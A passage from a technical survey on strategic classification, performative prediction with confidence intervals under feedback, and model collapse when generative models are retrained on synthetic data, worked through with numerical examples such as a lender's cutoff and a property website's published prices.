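An institution that sees only altered data can obtain unaltered data by temporarily accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, since nobody then has a reason to change anything. Cohen and colleagues use this method to show that learning from altered data requires no larger a sample than learning from unaltered data, if the possible changes are known and applicants are i.i.d. Because of selective labels, a lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes, so it would have to accept everyone, and in the example half of those loans would default.

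### Learning from one applicant at a time

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the learner knows people's costs of altering their features or sees the original features. Applicants arrive one by one, and after each decision the learner sees the altered features and the true label. The aim is low Stackelberg regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss the best fixed rule would have had if the same people had responded to that rule.

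Ordinary regret compares rules on the recorded data, so a lender that keeps its cutoff at 0.6 has none, because no other cutoff does better on the scores it recorded. Its Stackelberg regret, which accounts for how applicants would have responded to a different cutoff, grows by about 10 errors per 100 applicants, because a cutoff of 0.7 would have made no errors.

Dong and colleagues give an algorithm whose average Stackelberg regret shrinks to zero, even if an adversary chooses the applicants. The guarantee requires a linear rule with a smooth or hinge-shaped loss, a cost of altering data that rises suitably with the size of the change (such as squared distance), and qualified people who never alter their data.

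Familiar learning algorithms can fail when people alter their data. The halving algorithm follows the majority of its remaining candidate rules and discards those that were wrong. If one of N rules is perfect, it makes at most log₂ N mistakes on unaltered data. Now suppose applicants can obtain any one of ten certificates, and each of ten rules accepts a different certificate. Most of the rules reject any given certificate, so the algorithm rejects a qualified applicant. Each rule used alone would have accepted this person, who would have obtained the certificate it required. The algorithm therefore discards none of the rules and repeats the mistake forever. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, repair the algorithm, but the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to the number of possible alterations. They prove that no deterministic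 method can avoid this growth.

These guarantees limit the total loss over many rounds, so the loss in a single round can still be large. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld object that financial regulators and school examiners often can't try out a series of rules.

### Gaming or real improvement?

An applicant who pays off debts to raise a credit score also becomes more likely to repay. In the lending example, if every gain in score were real, a cutoff of 0.5 would produce no errors and the share of qualified people would rise from 50% to 70%. A cutoff of 0.7 would also produce no errors, but the share would stay at 50%. The lender therefore can't choose between these cutoffs on accuracy alone. If half of each gain were real, the lowest cutoff without errors would be 0.6.

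A sample of unaltered data doesn't show how much of a gain would be real improvement rather than gaming. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes Miller and colleagues' result that designing rules to reward improvement and discourage gaming is as hard as working out which features cause the outcome.

Learning can also be harder when people really improve than when they only game the rule. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) constructs a problem that is learnable when people only game, but when they improve, no finite sample guarantees an expected error below 1/16. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves learnability for linear rules, but assumes that the learner can look up the true probability of being qualified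 for any set of features.

*Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) shows that the most accurate rule can favour people with weaker evidence of good behaviour, because the choice of rule affects how many people behave well.

### Do people respond as the model assumes?

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports the largest experiment on this question. The researchers gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. They first paid participants to change randomly chosen habits, to measure how hard each was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. They then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. Revealing the classification rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average,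 compared with about 8% for models that accounted for the measured difficulty of changing each habit.

People respond to incentives, but not necessarily in the best way. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, showed 100 Americans the exact weights of an admissions algorithm and asked how a relative should divide ten hours of preparation. When the algorithm used two equally weighted features, 21 of 27 participants found an optimal answer, but only 1 of 24 did when it used four features with unequal weights. Participants in the four-feature group gave the most important feature an average of about four hours instead of the optimal eight. The choice was hypothetical, so people might take more care over a real application.

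Such mistakes can hurt the institution as well as help it. The cutoff of 0.7 depends on qualified people raising their scores competently. If applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 did nothing, the institution would wrongly reject 20% of all applicants. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) therefore replaces the rational applicant with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities.

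When the rule is secret, people still respond to what they think it is. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) cites evidence that candidates present themselves as more analytical when an algorithm assesses them. Secrecy also makes responses harder to predict, and Podimata reports that secrecy can raise or lower the institution's error.

### Who moves first?

The standard model assumes that the institution commits to a rule and people then adapt. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the order depends on who updates faster. If a company retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their emails weekly, the spammers in effect move first, and they do best by anticipating how the retrained filter will treat their emails. Ride-sharing drivers have used the same strategy by logging off together,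 waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and logging back on.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that in a logistic regression model with fixed labels, both sides can do better when the people lead. Suppose effort adds the same amount to every score. A lender that retrains immediately will subtract that amount, so applicants as a group gain nothing and are better off not making the effort. The theory treats the population as a single player, but one applicant among thousands can't move the cutoff, so they still gain by raising their own score. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that frequent retraining could perform poorly, converge slowly or never settle.

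### The burden on honest applicants

Moving the lender's cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7 removes the last 10% of errors but quadruples the average burden on qualified people. Dong and colleagues similarly object that the most accurate spam filter may work only if legitimate senders also rewrite their emails to get past it.

The burden is heavier for people who must pay more for changes. If one group pays £100 for each 0.01 increase in score, its members can raise their scores by only 0.1, and a cutoff of 0.7 rejects the 20% of its qualified members whose original scores are between 0.5 and 0.6. Lowering the cutoff to 0.6 would accept them, but also unqualified members of the other group.

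Levanon and Rosenfeld add a penalty for such costs to the training objective and report that users benefit greatly for a small loss of accuracy. In the original example, lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.65 makes 5% of decisions wrong but cuts the average cost to qualified people from £200 to about £113.

### Rules drawn at random

Suppose qualified applicants hold two certificates and unqualified applicants hold neither, but can forge each one for 60% of what acceptance is worth. The institution has time to check only one per applicant. If it always checks the same certificate, every unqualified applicant forges that one and passes. If it picks one at random after people apply, forging one certificate gives a 50% chance of passing, which is worth less than the forgery costs. Forging both guarantees passing but costs 120% of what acceptance is worth, so nobody forges either.

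Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, note that the best randomised rule can't be worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed rule is a randomised rule that gives one classifier probability 1. On three datasets, choosing between two decision trees with equal probability beat the best single tree when altering data was neither very easy nor very hard. Concealing a fixed rule sometimes worked even better, but only until people pooled a few observations of its decisions, whereas seeing past random choices between the trees doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

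Ahmadi and colleagues study an online problem in which an adversary chooses the applicants. If the institution draws its rule after people respond, it can't prevent regret from growing in proportion to the number of applicants, T. If it draws the rule and reveals it before they respond, regret can grow as slowly as T^(2/3), because the draw prevents the adversary from tailoring the next applicant to the rule. Geary and Gouk's conclusion about timing seems opposite because they study a different problem, comparing the best lottery with the best fixed rule for a given population, where uncertainty deters gaming.

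Randomisation also means that two identical applicants can receive different decisions, which Podimata notes can be legally problematic.

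## Can confidence intervals and error bounds be given when deployment changes the population?

Suppose that each month a property website publishes the average asking price of 100 new listings for two-bedroom flats, and sellers look at this figure when they set their prices. The asking prices have a standard deviation of £50,000, and their mean is £60,000 plus 0.8 times the last published figure. The stable point is £300,000, because publishing that figure leads to listings with the same mean.

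The average of 100 listings has a standard error of £5,000. If one month's figure is £5,000 too high, the next month's listings have a mean of £304,000. Without further errors, the mean the month after would be £303,200. In practice, new sampling errors occur before the effects of the old ones have disappeared.

Let e be the strength of the sellers' response, here 0.8. Each month's error is e times the previous month's error plus an independent sampling error with variance σ²/n. The variance V of the total error therefore follows

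V(next month) = e² × V(this month) + σ²/n,

and approaches (σ²/n)/(1 − e²). With e = 0.8, this is 2.78 times the variance of a single month's sampling error, so the standard deviation is about £8,300 instead of £5,000.

The usual 95% interval is the published figure plus or minus £9,800. It contains the mean of that month's listings 95% of the time, but it contains the stable point only about 76% of the time. Using more listings doesn't raise the 76%, because the interval and the accumulated error shrink at the same rate. Coverage of the stable point would be 91% with e = 0.5 and 61% with e = 0.9. A self-defeating response with e = −0.8 lowers coverage as much as e = 0.8 does, because coverage depends only on e².

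The website can restore coverage by making the interval 1.67 times as wide, but this requires knowing e. It also has to allow for the error left over from its first figure. If that figure was £340,000, the figure after ten months will still be about £4,300 too high on average.

### Inherited error in larger models

Li and colleagues proved in 2025 that errors accumulate in the same way in models with many parameters. They compare the model that a developer gets after t rounds of retraining, with n data points per round, with the model that unlimited data would have given after the same t rounds. For any fixed t, the difference multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution as n grows. In a later extension of this work, subtitled *From Policy Feedback to Self-Evolving Systems*, Gao, Wen and colleagues write the covariance of this distribution as

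Vₜ₊₁ = Jₜ Vₜ Jₜᵀ + Sₜ, starting from V₀ = 0.

Sₜ is the covariance that ordinary statistics would give for a single round. The matrix Jₜ measures how much the retrained model changes when the deployed model changes slightly. With one parameter, Jₜ is a number, and the formula is the same as the website's.

The proof splits each round's error into new sampling error and error inherited from earlier rounds. Once the developer has deployed a model, the next batch of data is i.i.d., so standard theory describes the new sampling error. The inherited error is small when n is large, so a linear approximation of its effect is enough.

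This gives an interval for the model after t rounds. An interval for the stable point must also cover the remaining distance between that model and the stable point. If each round of retraining multiplies this distance by at most εβ/γ, as in the convergence theorem for performative prediction, the distance after t rounds is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the initial one. Li and colleagues add this amount to the interval. Halving the rest of the interval's width takes four times as much data. Under Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues' bound, the same improvement takes a far larger increase when the data have many variables.

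Developers can check that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, because they choose it. They can't confirm the limit ε on the population's response, since it must hold even for models that nobody has deployed. The theorem also requires that any data point possible under one model be possible under all of them, and that its probability change smoothly as the model changes. Applicants who raise their scores to exactly a lender's cutoff can violate this requirement, because moving the cutoff moves the whole cluster of scores.

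### Measuring the response by perturbing the model

The website can't estimate e from a single month's listings, because all the sellers saw the same figure. It could do so by showing a separate group of sellers a figure £10,000 higher. If e is 0.8, their listings should average £8,000 more. But with 100 listings in each group, the standard error would be 0.71, too large for the estimate to be useful. With 10,000 listings in each group, it would be 0.07. This precision matters because a website that put e at 0.7 instead of 0.8 would get 90% coverage instead of 95%.

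Li and colleagues use the same idea for larger models. In each round, the developer also deploys one slightly altered version of the model for each parameter, for example by charging different prices in different local markets. A larger alteration makes the estimate less noisy but more biased if the response isn't linear. The theory requires the alteration to shrink as the sample size n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n. A model with 28 parameters needs 28 extra groups of people in every round, so the method suits models with few parameters.

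The developer then fits a model of how the probability of each data point changes with the deployed parameters. The proof assumes this model can represent the true relationship. The developer can skip the perturbations if they already know how the probabilities change, for instance because deployment affects the data only through a random assignment rule that they wrote.

### Adding machine predictions to scarce labels

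Each round needs new labels, which may be expensive. Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. Suppose the website has descriptions of 100,000 flats but prices for only 100. It can predict all the prices with a model, average the predictions, and subtract the model's mean error on the 100 known prices. If the model overestimates every price by £20,000, the subtraction removes that error. If the predictions explain three quarters of the variation in prices, the standard error falls from £5,000 to about £2,500.

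Li and colleagues extend this method to repeated deployment. In each round, they choose how much weight to give the predictions, so that poor predictions count for less. In the website's case, halving every month's sampling error also halves the accumulated error. The unlabelled data must come from the same round as the labels, because older descriptions may reflect sellers' responses to an earlier figure.

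### Tests on lending, schools and a language-model router

Gao, Wen and colleagues test the intervals in three simulated settings, with 10,000 repetitions each. In the first, a lender raises interest rates when its model predicts more defaults, which drives away low-risk borrowers. This setting has two versions, one with mild feedback and one in which the mix of borrowers changes abruptly as the model changes.

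The second setting uses data from a study of growth-mindset lessons, which encourage students to see ability as something they can develop. A model predicts which students will reach an achievement threshold, and students with low predictions are more likely to get the lessons. A simulator fitted to the study's data generates the outcomes.

The third setting is a router that chooses between a fast and a slow mode of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each question, the router samples a mode five times, and the model produces an answer each time. Answers are scored by correctness minus a small penalty for length, and the mode that produced the best answer becomes the label for retraining. The router therefore influences the labels it learns from. If both modes were equally good and the router chose the slow mode 70% of the time, the slow mode would also produce the best answer 70% of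 the time.

The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals (or regions, for models with several parameters) contained the stable point. Feedback strength is the size of J near the stable point.

| Setting | Rounds | Feedback strength | First round only | Last round, ignoring inherited error | Last round, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, mild | 6 | 0.008 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
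| Lending, strong | 20 | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Schools | 24 | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Router | 55 | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The first-round intervals fail because one round of training doesn't reach the stable point. They contained their own target about 95% of the time in every setting. More data would make them contain the stable point less often, because they would narrow around the wrong value.

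Inherited error matters only when feedback is strong. In the second lending setting, intervals that ignored inherited error contained the model's unlimited-data counterpart 88.8% of the time, close to the 89% that the website's formula predicts with e = 0.57. The full method's intervals contained it 94.7% of the time. Intervals for the stable point have higher coverage because they include an extra allowance for incomplete convergence.

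In the school and router settings, correcting for inherited error made almost no difference. The correction may matter more in real deployments, partly because the loss in all of these tests includes a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, as the theory requires, but it also weakens the feedback.

The stable router was also far from the best one. On mathematics questions, the slow mode scored 0.71 on average and the fast mode 0.11. The stable router chose the slow mode for only 56% of these questions, which raised the average score from 0.41 to 0.45. A stable point can therefore have a narrow interval around it and still be a poor policy.

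Running 24 rounds could be impractical, since it would take 24 years if schools retrained the model once a year. A few rounds might have been enough, because each round near the stable point removed at least 87% of the remaining distance. But the researchers continued until a worst-case bound on that distance was below 0.001.

### Many updates and several learners

A developer who can update a model thousands of times can average all the versions. If the website averaged its figures over 100 months, the average would have a standard error of about £2,500. Treating the months as independent would give a standard error of £500, and the resulting 95% interval would contain the stable point only about 30% of the time.

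Cutler and colleagues proved in 2024 that such averages approach a normal distribution for stochastic gradient descent, a common training method, as the number of updates goes to infinity. Gao, Wen and colleagues object that this theory doesn't suit policy-making, where only a few costly deployments may be feasible. They also point out that Cutler and colleagues give no method for estimating the covariance from data.

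Learners may also affect one another. If one bank tightens its lending rules, the applicants it rejects may go to other banks and change those banks' data. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, prove a central limit theorem for this case, in which the covariance of each bank's estimate includes the effect of errors in the other banks' estimates.

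Suppose two websites each publish prices, and the mean of each site's listings shifts by 0.5 times its own last published price plus 0.3 times its competitor's. If a site corrected for its own influence but ignored its competitor's, its 95% confidence intervals would have only about 90% coverage.

The theorem's condition becomes stricter as the number of learners grows. With four identical banks, the equivalent of the ratio εβ/γ must be below 0.5 for each bank, rather than below 1 as for a single bank. A bank would find the condition hard to check because it depends on other banks' losses and customers.

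Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, no well-behaved estimator of the retrained models has a smaller covariance in large samples. They also give intervals for performative optima, or for the corresponding equilibrium between several learners. These intervals require a model of how the population responds, and if that model is wrong, they cover the optimum under the wrong model.

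### When a pilot group responds differently from everyone else

The theorems so far assume that each round draws a fresh sample from the population after it has responded to the current model. In a pilot project, a developer may instead retrain on the same few people as they respond, and then deploy the model to everyone. Rodemann and colleagues study three cases: predictions may affect only the sample, as when nobody outside the pilot sees them; only the population, as when a developer trains a model on old records and then deploys it; or both.

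The main bound for the first case limits how much worse the model is, on the original population, than the best model of its kind. After T rounds of training on n people, of whom at most m change their data in any round, the bound is the sum of three terms:

1. A sampling term, L × (log(C/δ)/(cn))^(1/ν), limits how far the original sample may be from the population. L limits how fast the loss can change, δ is a permitted failure probability, ν is the number of variables, and C and c are constants.
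2. A response term, L × A × K × (m/n)^(1/p) × D, limits the damage from training on people who have responded. A limits how much the trained model changes when the data shift, D is the largest possible distance between two data points, and p depends on how the theory measures distance between distributions.
3. A complexity term, which shrinks like 1/√n, accounts for choosing the best of many possible models on a limited sample.

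The factor K in the second term is 0 for one round of training, 1 for two rounds, 1 + r for three, 1 + r + r² for four, and so on, where r = ε(1 + A). If r is 0.5, K never exceeds 2. If r is 2, K reaches 511 after ten rounds.

When there are many variables, the sampling term shrinks very slowly as data is added. With ten variables, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. The response term doesn't shrink with more data if the same share of people keeps responding.

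When both the pilot group and the population respond to the model, they may do so in opposite ways. Suppose the model would be wrong about 20% of people if nobody reacted. In the pilot, 10% of people change their behaviour to match predictions that would have been wrong, so the measured error rate is 10%. In the population, 10% of people defy predictions that would have been right, so the error rate is 30%. The gap between the two error rates is twice the share of people who respond in each group. For the same reason, the bound for this case contains a term 2LR, where R limits how far either group's distribution can move.

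Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is strongest for the first model, trained before anyone in the pilot responded. They recommend using later rounds only to estimate how many people respond. This is consistent with the case for repeated retraining, in which each new sample comes from the population the model will serve. Their formula for combining the rounds treats them as independent, even though the same people appear in each one.

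### What German job-seekers' records add

To illustrate the bounds, Rodemann and colleagues used records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had at least one changed feature. The researchers used the changed data to retrain a model that predicts who will stay unemployed. They report with 95% confidence that the model's expected loss exceeds its training loss by at most 0.3. On this scale, predicting a probability of 50% for everyone always gives a loss of 0.69.

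The reported bound appears to be too low. The calculation sets the unknown constants C and c to 1, and it takes a square root where the theorem requires a fourth root. Correcting the root raises the sampling term from 0.02 to 0.20. With the other values given in the paper, the response term is at least 0.87, not 0.29. The total then exceeds 1, which is too large to show that the model is better than predicting 50% for everyone.

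A second calculation simulates a job centre that trains between 1% and 50% of job-seekers, choosing those with the highest predicted risk, and assumes that everyone trained finds work. The response term alone rises from about 5.6 to about 40 as the share trained increases. Rodemann and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it.

The bounds don't prove that such a trade-off is unavoidable, because they are upper limits on the error, which can rise without the error itself rising. They allow for any response of a given size, however perverse. A job centre that recorded who received training, and left a random group of high-risk people untrained, could learn both what the training does and what happens without it. It would then face a more familiar trade-off, because the people left untrained would miss out on help.

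Developers can verify the conditions on the loss and the type of model, because they choose both. The number of people who respond is harder to establish, because some job-seekers' records would have changed within 14 days anyway and, as Rodemann and colleagues note, historical records of predictions are rarely available. The bounds also assume that the original sample is i.i.d. from the population and that the population responds at the same rate as the sample, and a pilot confined to Bavaria wouldn't ensure either.

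### Lowering a threshold in steps

A lender may not need to estimate a stable point if it can keep the harm from its decisions within a limit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, extend risk control to populations that respond to the decision rule. Their method adjusts a single threshold λ and leaves the underlying model unchanged. In their lending example, the lender automatically approves anyone with a predicted risk of at most 1 − λ and sends everyone else to a human reviewer. The method starts at λ = 1, where automatic approvals can do no harm, and then repeats three steps:

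1. Collect n new cases under the current threshold.
2. Find the lowest new threshold at which (average loss on these cases) + (margin for sampling error) + τ × (reduction in λ) is at most the limit α.
3. Deploy the new threshold, and stop once the reductions become small.

The term with τ allows for the population's response to the new threshold. Suppose the limit on bad approvals is 10%, and lowering λ by 0.1 adds 2 percentage points of bad approvals directly and another 2 once applicants respond. Ignoring sampling error, the lowest acceptable threshold is 0.75. A lender that ignored the response would go straight to 0.5, where the true rate is 20%. With τ = 0.3, the method goes from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.76 and 0.752, with true rates of 8%, 9.6% and 9.9%.

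Li, Chen and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, every threshold along the way stays within the limit. The final threshold is also not much more cautious than necessary. With a suitable margin for sampling error, this holds for finite samples. The guarantee requires that the loss never rises as λ rises, and that τ is at least γ, the largest change in losses that the population's response can cause per unit change in λ. In the example, γ is 0.2, and a lender that chose τ = 0.1 would reach a true rate of 13% at the first step.

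The method tolerates applicants who cluster at a cutoff, as long as the losses change gradually. In the main experiment, simulated credit applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 if this was enough for automatic approval. With 2,000 cases per round and a limit of 30%, the method controlled the final risk for every τ above γ, which was at most 1.38, and for some smaller values of τ, including 0.5. A larger τ led to smaller steps and more rounds. The 30% limit was loose, however, because half of the applicants had serious payment problems by design, so even approving everyone would have given a rate of only 50%.

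A second experiment limited the average loss in the worst 10% of cases, with payment problems at a more realistic rate of 6.4%. This required a τ ten times as large as γ and 10,000 cases per round. Even then, the method guaranteed only that the final risk would be between 0.13 and the limit of 0.25.

The procedure needs labels for people whom the current threshold doesn't approve. The first threshold approves almost no one, so human reviewers would have to approve enough risky applicants to learn who repays. The lender must also wait for applicants to finish responding before it takes each new step.

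Li, Chen and colleagues could check γ because they wrote the rule for how applicants respond, but they acknowledge that γ is usually unknown. They suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a large enough τ. A lender could also estimate the response from the steps it has already taken. In the example, the data collected at λ = 1 predict a 4% rate of bad approvals at λ = 0.8, and the true rate is 8%, which implies a response of 0.2 per unit of λ. But the guarantee depends on how applicants will respond to the next step, and they may respond more strongly than before.

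## What happens when generative models are trained on their own output?

A generative model produces new data, such as text or images, that resemble its training data. Suppose one developer trains a model on real photographs and publishes the pictures it generates. Another developer trains a second model on those pictures, a third model is trained on the second one's output, and so on. Later models in this chain can be worse than earlier ones. Researchers call this decline "model collapse", though they disagree about what counts as collapse.

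Given the current model, each round's output is an i.i.d. sample, so the standard guarantees hold for statements about that model, but not about the original distribution. For example, a model fitted to the heights of 100 people can generate a million more heights, but these contain no information about real people beyond what was in the first 100.

### A normal distribution refitted to itself

Suppose the real data are normal with variance 1. In each generation, a statistician fits a normal distribution to 100 points and draws 100 new points from it for the next generation. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. On average this is 1% too low, because the points lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. Each generation lowers the expected variance by another 1%, so after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of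 the original.

Dividing the sum of squares by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias. The expected variance is then 1 in every generation, yet the variance still tends to zero with probability one. The same thing happens to a gambler's wealth if they stake half of it on each fair bet. A win and a loss together leave them with 75% of what they had, so almost everyone who keeps playing ends up with next to nothing, and average wealth holds steady only because a few gamblers become very rich.

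The variance, like the gambler's wealth, is a martingale, but in a typical run it shrinks by about 1% per generation. The median variance is about 0.36 after 100 generations and 0.00004 after 1,000. By then only about 1% of runs have a variance above 1, but some of those variances are so large that the average over all runs is still 1.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove a limit on how long this takes. With n points per generation, the probability that the standard deviation after k generations is still more than a fraction ε of its original value is at most

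(1/ε) × exp(−k/(4n−1)).

With 100 points, about 2,100 generations are enough to bring the standard deviation below a tenth of its original value with 95% probability. With a million points, the formula gives about 21 million generations.

The mean also drifts, because each generation adds a new sampling error to the old ones. Under maximum likelihood, the variance of the accumulated error approaches 1, the variance of a single draw from the original distribution. The model therefore ends up producing nearly the same number every time, and that number is typically about as far from the true mean as a random data point.

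Rare items disappear much sooner than the variance does. Suppose each generation of a text is made by drawing words at random according to their frequencies in the previous generation. Under Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs once in the original has about a 63% chance of surviving one generation and a 16% chance of surviving ten. A word that occurs ten times has an 82% chance of surviving ten. Each word's expected number of occurrences stays the same, so the rare words that survive become more common on average.

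### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They then fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset of the same size. They ran each version of the experiment five times, for nine generations after the first model.

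Performance was measured by perplexity on real test articles. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text alone then raised it by 20 to 28 points. In a second version of the experiment, every generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. The models in that version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference.

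The generated text became more predictable overall, but it also began to include passages that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition didn't help and doubled the perplexity.

The normal example used random draws, but the researchers in this experiment generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation. Beam search favours common phrases even with a perfect model and unlimited data, so sampling error can't account for all of the narrowing.

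### Keeping the old data

In the first version of that experiment, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with accumulating data, where each new model trains on the real data and all the synthetic data so far.

Their theory uses linear regression with d inputs and T data points per round. The first model learns from real labels with noise variance σ². Each later round reuses the same inputs and takes its labels from the latest model's predictions plus fresh noise. The first model's expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is σ²d/(T−d−1). The error after n rounds is a multiple of this:

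| Training data for round n | Multiple after 10 rounds | Multiple after 100 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic set only | 10 | 100 | grows in proportion to n |
| Synthetic set n times as large, from the latest model | 2.9 | 5.2 | grows like ln n |
| Real data and all synthetic sets | 1.55 | 1.63 | stays below π²/6, or 1.645 |

When data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much as the first round's did and adds 1/i² as much variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so the total variance stays bounded. If each model is trained only on the latest set, every round adds as much variance as the first, and the total grows without limit. A developer with purely synthetic data can still keep the total finite by enlarging each round's sample fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats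 retraining as a random walk and finds that sample sizes growing slightly faster than the number of rounds are enough.

Accumulating data limits the damage, but in this theory the first model remains the best. After 100 rounds, the training set is 100 times as large, but the error is 63% higher than the first model's. With 100 times as much real data, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of the first model's.

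Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so even the "real" data were synthetic. When new data replaced the old, the test loss of a model with 9 million parameters rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth round and to 2.91 by the tenth. When new data were added to the old, the loss fell to 1.74 by the fourth round. Generating text at a lower temperature, which favours the most likely words, raised the loss under replacement to 9.85 in the tenth round, but the loss was still only 1.75 in the fourth round when data accumulated.

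The slight improvement under accumulation probably comes from longer training, since a larger dataset means more training steps. In a test on a fifth of the stories, three rounds of added synthetic data lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Training three times on the real stories instead of once lowered it to 1.99.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error rose slowly, and details such as glasses became rarer in its pictures, although the model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

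### Has a model collapsed if its error levels off?

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some require the error to grow without limit, some require only that it exceed the error from training on real data alone, and others concern the loss of variety or of rare cases. In one experiment with a face generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

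Even a single paper can mix definitions of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in the normal example, with the unbiased variance estimate, the expected squared distance between the model and the original distribution grows to infinity. Schaeffer and colleagues note that this growth comes from the drifting mean, and that the vanishing variance, which most people associate with collapse, adds only a bounded amount.

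They also argue that replacement is unrealistic, because the data already on the internet stays there after a model is trained. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion, and developers already hold large stores of text from before chatbots were common. Schaeffer worked on both papers. He and his colleagues conclude that error is unlikely to grow without limit, but they expect models to lose some rare kinds of data and say it's unclear how many.

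This forecast depends on the share of text that is machine-written. In February 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which Schaeffer and colleagues give as a thousandth of all the words people produce. This figure is a weak guide to what training sets contain today because it is old, it includes private conversations that never reach the web, and developers filter the text they collect.

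*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally remains worse than training on the same amount of real data, unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. Performance generally degrades more in larger models when the synthetic data differ substantially from the real data.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the error in the synthetic data stays constant. If 10% of the data come from a generator whose mean is off by 1, the mean of the mixture is off by 0.1, however much data the developer collects. But if the developer refits the generator each round to data that include fresh real points, the generator's error can shrink, and so can the harm from its output.

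### Fresh data that nobody has labelled as real

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study this second case for normal distributions. Each new batch mixes fresh real points with points from the current model, and the developer can't tell them apart, so all of them go into one growing pool. If batches have equal size, the fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when the sum of

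(share of real data in round t) / t

over all rounds is infinite. Any fixed share of real data meets this condition, even 1%. A share that shrinks like 1/ln t does too, but one that shrinks like 1/√t does not. With no fresh data at all, the mean squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. When more than half of each batch is real, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the pool size, as it would with purely real data. When the synthetic share α is above one half, the error falls only in proportion to N^(−2(1−α)). Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data at α = 90%, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%.

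In calculations for a pool of a million points, 90% of them synthetic, the pooled mean was only about as accurate as the mean of 100 real points. The pool contained about 100,000 real points, so identifying them would allow a much more accurate estimate.

Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10. Its images improved on the first round's whenever the training batches included real pictures, but never when the batches were entirely synthetic. When the synthetic share was high, though, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict.

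Image generators have errors that a fitted normal distribution lacks. Diffusion models produce images by gradually removing noise, and *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that truncating this process is enough to make successive models drift from the real distribution, even with fresh data in every round. The drift can be small if most of the data are fresh. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a simulation in which the output stayed stable when 90% of each training set was fresh.

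A good fitting method isn't enough to prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, maximum likelihood avoids collapse if data accumulate across rounds and the sample size grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. This holds even as the share of real data approaches zero. But the paper also constructs models for which maximum likelihood would recover the true distribution given enough real data, yet which collapse arbitrarily quickly on synthetic data.

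### When someone chooses which outputs to keep

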